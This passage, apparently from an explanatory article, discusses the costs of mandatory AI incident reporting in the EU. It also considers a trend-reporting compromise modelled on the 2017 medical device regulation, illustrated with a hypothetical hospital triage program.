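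The main objection is the workload. If 1,000 products each generated 300 reports a year, and an official spent 20 minutes on each report, reading them would take 100,000 hours a year, which would occupy about 60 full-time staff. The EU as a whole could afford that, but the staff would spend most of their time on mistakes that someone had already corrected. Broad duties can also produce poor reports, since a company that fears punishment may describe every fault as vaguely as the law allows. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. The voluntary aviation system for reporting near misses attracts candid reports partly because it protects the people who send them.

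The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices contains a compromise. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's risks and benefits. A similar rule for AI would let the maker of the triage program send the authorities one report instead of 300. The report would give the rise in errors from 150 to 300, the number of patients ranked and the link with beta blockers. The maker could write it only if the hospitals had passed on their odd results, so deployers would also need a firmer duty than to inform the maker "where relevant".
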